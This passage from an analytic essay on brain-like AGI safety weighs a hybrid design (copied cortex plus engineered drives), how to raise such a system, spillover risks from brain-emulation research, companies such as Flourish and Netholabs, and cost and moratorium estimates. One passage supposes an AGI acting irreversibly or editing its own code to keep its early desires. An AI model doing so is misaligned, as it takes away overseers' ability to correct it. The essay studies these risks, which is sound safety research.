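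Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and other people. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of a fixed number of sounds, then showed them pictures of objects. The babies looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of sounds, though they had had little time to learn this. Byrnes attributes such early abilities to the brainstem, and gives a similar explanation for why foals can walk within an hour of birth. Looking times alone cannot show which part of the brain is responsible, so the experiment challenges his theory but doesn't refute it.

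Overall, the evidence suggests that the cortex learns most of its content but starts with more guidance than a network with random weights, though scientists remain divided. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, researchers who build computer models of the cortex often assume it learns from scratch, while most evolutionary psychologists and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum would probably disagree. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network.

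Inborn moral tendencies matter much more for trust than inborn knowledge of numbers, which a machine could easily learn. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) seemed to find such tendencies in a famous experiment. They showed infants a puppet-like character struggling up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. Afterwards, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. But when Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with hundreds of infants in laboratories around the world, only about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. Even a real preference for helpers could come from the steering subsystem.

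Inborn structure in the cortex would strengthen the case for the hybrid only if it affected motives and showed up in recordings. Current recordings are poor in the frontal regions, where such structure would matter most. Cases of people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy are a better reason for concern about the from-scratch design, though they don't show whether the damaged part contained innate knowledge or was just needed for learning.

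### Raising a machine

Even if the cortex starts empty, the builders would still have to provide the experience that fills it. Byrnes argues against the common suggestion of raising the AGI in a loving human family, because people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees and some of those attempts ended in serious injuries. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in an older essay that children respond to kind parents because they have drives that make them do so, and that a kind upbringing would not change a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

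In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk and colleagues (2017) propose a more careful version, in which the system is given human social drives and then raised in a family. Byrnes writes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that this upbringing would probably work but may be impractical. If the system needed 5,000 hours of conversation with people, that would take about 30 weeks at human speed, compared with one week for everything else. Ten copies could talk to different people at once and merge what they learned, which might cut the 30 weeks to three, but a rival team that skipped the conversations would still finish first.

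Byrnes would therefore have the system learn mostly by watching videos of people, which it could play at high speed. He thinks educated Westerners overestimate how much children learn from deliberate teaching, and cites anthropological evidence that such teaching is rare in most cultures. Engineers could also label the people in the videos to influence whom the system admires.

Videos could teach a system a great deal about people and could trigger its Sympathy Reward. But people in a video don't react to the viewer, so Byrnes expects that Approval Reward would need live conversations. Engineers might replace some of these with conversations with simulated people, perhaps played by language models, which could run at any speed. The system would then learn to please the simulations, even where they reacted differently from real people. If it worked out that they were not real, it might also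 learn that some apparent people don't matter. Simulated people therefore seem more suitable for practising social skills than for teaching a system to care about anyone.

Byrnes expects most effects of childhood to fade with long experience of the real world, with some important exceptions. An AGI might do something irreversible before those effects faded, or edit its own code to preserve its childhood desires. Extreme deprivation can also do lasting harm, as it does to children who grow up in very bad orphanages, and an AGI's childhood could be much stranger than theirs.

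The engineers would also have to decide when to stop teaching the system. If they kept telling it which acts were good, their lessons would eventually reward the wrong thing when it encountered new technologies. If they stopped, its understanding of the world would keep changing, and what it had learned about honesty might gradually change meaning. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has not solved the problem. Raising children poses the same problem, but most people's understanding of the world changes more slowly, and other people can correct them.

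### Whether language models make the question moot

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI because he doesn't believe language models will become AGI. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating people, so, unlike human societies, they can't keep working things out beyond what people already know. For example, at the start of 2026 he thought they were nowhere near being able to found a company and build it up over years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

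It is no longer plausible that systems that grew out of language models can only repeat what people have worked out. By late 2026, AI had solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics, and these systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Byrnes could still be right about long projects, since running a company for years is different from proving theorems.

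Asterisk's essay acknowledges that if language models become AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain may have little relevance to AI safety. Language models already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned from people who have it. Byrnes takes no position on whether this would last in more powerful models. Developers also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to improve language models, which makes them less like pure imitators and his warnings about rewards more relevant.

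## Would work on the hybrid bring the from-scratch design sooner?

Research on a hybrid might do harm by helping someone else build the from-scratch design sooner, even if the hybrid itself deserved more trust. The hybrid's team would publish papers, train staff and show that certain methods work. Other developers could use all of this without adopting the drive module or keeping the human starting point.

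This objection comes from the 2026 essay that warned about filling the gaps in an emulation with machine learning, and nobody seems to have raised it against hybrids in particular. The essay's main claim is that research towards whole brain emulation does more harm than good, because researchers will produce partial brain emulations along the way. A partial brain emulation reproduces some of the mechanisms behind human intelligence without reproducing a whole person. It doesn't have to talk or think, so even a very accurate model of a single neuron's behavior over long periods would count. A hybrid would be a partial emulation by design, since its builders copy only the cortex.

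### How part of a brain could become someone else's AGI

The argument has five steps:

1. To be useful, a model of the brain has to reproduce something that makes people intelligent.
2. Researchers will manage this long before they can reproduce everything that makes people decent, because some parts of the brain are far harder to study than others.
3. Other developers learn about it from publications, from staff who change jobs, or just from hearing that a method works.
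4. They make the copied part bigger and use machine learning to supply whatever is missing, training it to be useful rather than human.
5. They get a capable system without the human safeguards, earlier than they otherwise would have.

According to the essay, a finished emulation would be welcome, because an emulated person might find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. But the essay also argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that most projects would end up in that range.

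Keeping the work secret would help, but the author doubts that a project this large could avoid leaks for many years. Starting with animals might not help. A commenter suggested emulating a mouse first because it would pose little risk of taking over the world. The author replied that someone else could make the simulated mouse cortex many times larger and train it.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a partly copied brain would give AI developers something they don't already have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13, including the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

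The same memo roughly estimates, with help from the AI model Claude, how much spending $100 million on brain emulation would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of 0.21% of a year, or less than a day.

That average could hide a small chance of a large effect. In a more pessimistic version of the estimate, the same money speeds up AI by about four days on average. That could mean AGI certainly arrives four days sooner, or it could mean a roughly 1 in 500 chance that it arrives five years sooner. The essay attributes the poor record to neuroscience not yet having got far enough to offer AI companies much worth taking. A project that came close to emulating a person would have more to offer them.

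The author also makes a more general argument. Supporters of emulation hope that an emulated person could do something valuable that AI companies' systems can't, but the project would then have to put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. This is a good argument against projects that aim at greater intelligence, but it is weaker against a hybrid. The hybrid's supporters want a system that people can trust, which could be useful without being cleverer than other AI. For example, a frozen evaluator that predicted people's moral judgements well might contain no ability that AI companies lacked.

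### Byrnes's line between drives and learning

In the comments on the essay, Byrnes mostly agreed with it. He would guess, without much confidence, that work on whole brain emulation was harmful if he knew nothing else about it, but he thinks the details matter a great deal. In his view, understanding the steering subsystem helps alignment more than it helps anyone build AGI, while understanding the cortex's learning algorithm does the reverse. In his 2023 essay on connectomics, he hoped researchers would work out the steering subsystem first and the cortex much later.

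He thinks the opposite is happening. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and he expects the cortex to be easier to understand anyway. The steering subsystem contains a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as tracking loneliness, and he estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Complete wiring diagrams could show researchers which groups to study first, but would not explain them.

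A complete wiring diagram would include the cortex too, as would the proposed maps of five small mammals' brains. Byrnes doesn't expect mapping the cortex to help AI developers much, because a diagram records connections at one moment and shows only indirectly how the brain learned them. He also thinks a bigger map would add little to what scientists already know about the cortex's learning algorithm, since they have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it containing more than 500 million synapses.

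The essay's author is less sure, and doubts that anyone can reliably identify the safe projects in advance. AI safety researchers have often argued that a large gain in safety justified a small speed-up in AI. The author thinks the results were bad and that the people who funded the work failed to foresee this. The author compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably contains a good deal, but where the buyer can't tell which car it is.

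Byrnes called this an overreaction. He thinks speeding up AI should count heavily against a project without automatically ruling it out, and that people should judge each project on its merits. His example is research on reward functions, which he says developers almost never need in order to build AGI. The author accepted that such research is probably safe, but expected it to fail for much the same reason. If researchers avoid the question of how intelligence works, they may never learn what keeps a mind's values stable when it examines and changes itself.

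A disagreement about when AGI will arrive lay behind this. The author thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties and social pressure could delay it considerably. Byrnes thinks it is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, and that a worldwide halt to the relevant basic research is extremely unlikely. He wants slow projects such as connectomics to start now, since a basic map of a human brain might not be ready until about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. They agreed to leave the matter there.

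Recent progress in AI makes a wait of more than 20 years for AGI look less likely, which supports Byrnes's case for starting early. But if AGI could arrive before a human connectome, the connectome may come too late to help. Spillover from brain research would also matter less, because developers might build AGI without it.

Byrnes wants more work like the hybrid's drive module but fears work like its cortex. Some versions of the cortex are riskier than others, since he worries much more about revealing how a brain works out new things than about revealing what it already knows. Today's models trained on brain recordings predict how a cortex responds to films, sounds and stories, but don't reveal how it learns. Brain recordings have improved some speech models, so a little ability does transfer, but nothing close to a recipe for AGI.

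The danger of bringing the from-scratch design sooner grows if the builders want the most capable version of the hybrid, one that keeps learning. They would then need a learning rule, and the brain is an obvious place to look for one. A team that found the cortex's rule would have supplied the main missing piece of the from-scratch design.

Builders of the from-scratch design also have to find a brain-like learning algorithm, so this doesn't make their design the more responsible choice. It suggests an order of work for both teams, who could develop and test drives first, using small networks or existing AI, and leave the cortex's learning algorithm until they understood the drives. Meanwhile, a hybrid team could also collect recordings and build frozen models.

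### Flourish and Netholabs

At least two companies are already working on the cortical side. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* reported that Thomas Reardon, who led the work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising money for a company called Flourish. By June, Flourish had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos, and other investors included Alphabet's venture fund, GV.

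Flourish says a server's graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to narrow that gap. The essay quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who says the company wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. If Flourish succeeds, it will have the part of the from-scratch design that Byrnes would most like delayed. The essay says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

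Netholabs, a British company, is closer to the first half of a hybrid. It plans to record brain activity and behaviour in living systems and use the data to train what it hopes will be the world's largest neural foundation models. It expects these to lead to more efficient AI and more capable robots. In a directory of technology companies, Netholabs says its ultimate goal is to find scaling laws for whole brain emulation and mind uploading in humans. Scaling laws are rules for how a model improves as it gets bigger or learns from more data.

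The company specialises in recording animals over long periods while they behave naturally. Such recordings could fill some gaps in current data, because they would show animals making choices and learning from the results. This would make them more useful to a hybrid's builders than recordings of animals watching videos. Other developers might also use them to better understand how brains learn.

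As of December 2026, neither Flourish nor Netholabs appears to have published a plan for making a brain-like AGI safe, though either could have plans it hasn't made public. The publicity around Flourish is mostly about energy and money. Netholabs's home page doesn't cover safety, though it lists as a partner the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

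These companies also affect how much harm a separate hybrid project could do. The essay's author accepts that if Flourish or a similar group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project could add little further danger, and it might even make sense to race to finish one. But the author thinks other groups should still worry about spillover, because a particularly talented team might find something these companies would have missed.

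### Would a safer design arrive in time?

The other practical objection is that a brain-derived system might come too late, cost too much and deserve no special trust. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* makes this case against full emulation. It quotes Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 brain emulation report with Zanichelli and colleagues and guesses that the first human brain emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but might take decades longer. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

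AGI could then speed up the work, but neurons would still take months to grow for experiments, and researchers would have to test their methods on mice before scanning a person. The memo estimates that this would take at least six months after AGI arrived, and more realistically over a year.

Running the emulation would also be expensive, mainly because of memory. A computer has to store the state of 170 trillion synapses, and an H100, a widely used AI chip, holds only 80 gigabytes. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 H100s, which at $2 an hour each comes to $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker.

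Many of these figures would not apply to a hybrid:

| Estimate for a detailed emulation | Does it apply to a recording-trained model? |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for each copy | No, because the model stores its own weights and not every human synapse |
| About $4 billion to scan one brain in a year, with some 16,000 microscopes | No, because researchers record living people |
| At least six months of work after AGI arrives | Partly, because builders may still need experiments on how neurons learn |
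| Small errors in the learning rules could change its personality | Yes, if it keeps learning |

Nobody knows how large an artificial cortex would have to be, but a network with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fit on 25 H100s. At $2 an hour each, those would cost $50 an hour. The hybrid's bigger problem is getting enough good recordings of people, which cheap computing wouldn't solve.

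The doubts about trusting an emulation apply to the hybrid more than the costs do. The memo's author thinks an inaccurate upload might behave like someone who was drunk or insane, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Making the copy much cleverer would alter its mind far more than any drug would. A hybrid would start out less like a person than an emulation would, so there is even less reason to assume it would cope.

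The memo also claims that people can see much more of what happens inside language models than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. The second half is more convincing than the first. Engineers could read the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation, just as they can read every number inside a language model. The hard part in both cases is working out what the numbers mean. Researchers have had much more practice at this with language models, but they could adapt many of the same tools to a recording-trained model, which is also an artificial neural network. The claim is therefore a stronger argument against a detailed emulation than against a hybrid.

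### If AI development slows down

The best reply to the timing objection is that a safer design could still be valuable, even if it arrived late, if governments paused or slowed other AI work. The memo accepts that a global moratorium is the scenario in which emulation is most promising, and it estimates the value of starting early.

Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance that this makes the difference between finishing before the collapse and finishing after it is roughly:

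Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The memo assumes that T is 12 and that spending $100 million now would save only 0.3 months, because AI could later redo most of the work. The formula peaks at about 0.9%, when h is one in twelve. If the moratorium were much more stable, the emulations would arrive in time anyway, and if it were much less stable, they would be too late even with the head start.

Because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the memo uses 0.3%. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that countries would agree to a moratorium in that case, and a drop of ten percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if the emulations arrived in time. Multiplying these four numbers gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million, which the author considers a poor return.

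All of these inputs are guesses, and some would differ for a hybrid. Research on drives could help both brain-like designs, whether or not anyone finished a hybrid. Collecting brain recordings early might save more than 0.3 months, because AI can't make a person watch a film or live through a day any faster. However, a well-funded project could make up for lost time by scanning many more people at once.

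A moratorium would also make the spillover problem more serious, because if a hybrid team discovered how the cortex learns, its results could help others break the moratorium. One commenter on the essay argued that funding whole brain emulation would be the safest thing to do after a ban on AGI research. The essay's author replied that emulation research is AGI research.

Regulators could try to allow work on drives and frozen evaluators while restricting the search for brain-like learning algorithms. That would be hard to enforce, because people can do much of that search with small models and little computing power. Byrnes also warns that researchers developing replacements for language models often sincerely believe their own approach is safer, and could use public support for a pause to promote it. A hybrid team could easily make the same mistake, so before exempting it, regulators would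 need to know whether it was studying drives or learning algorithms.
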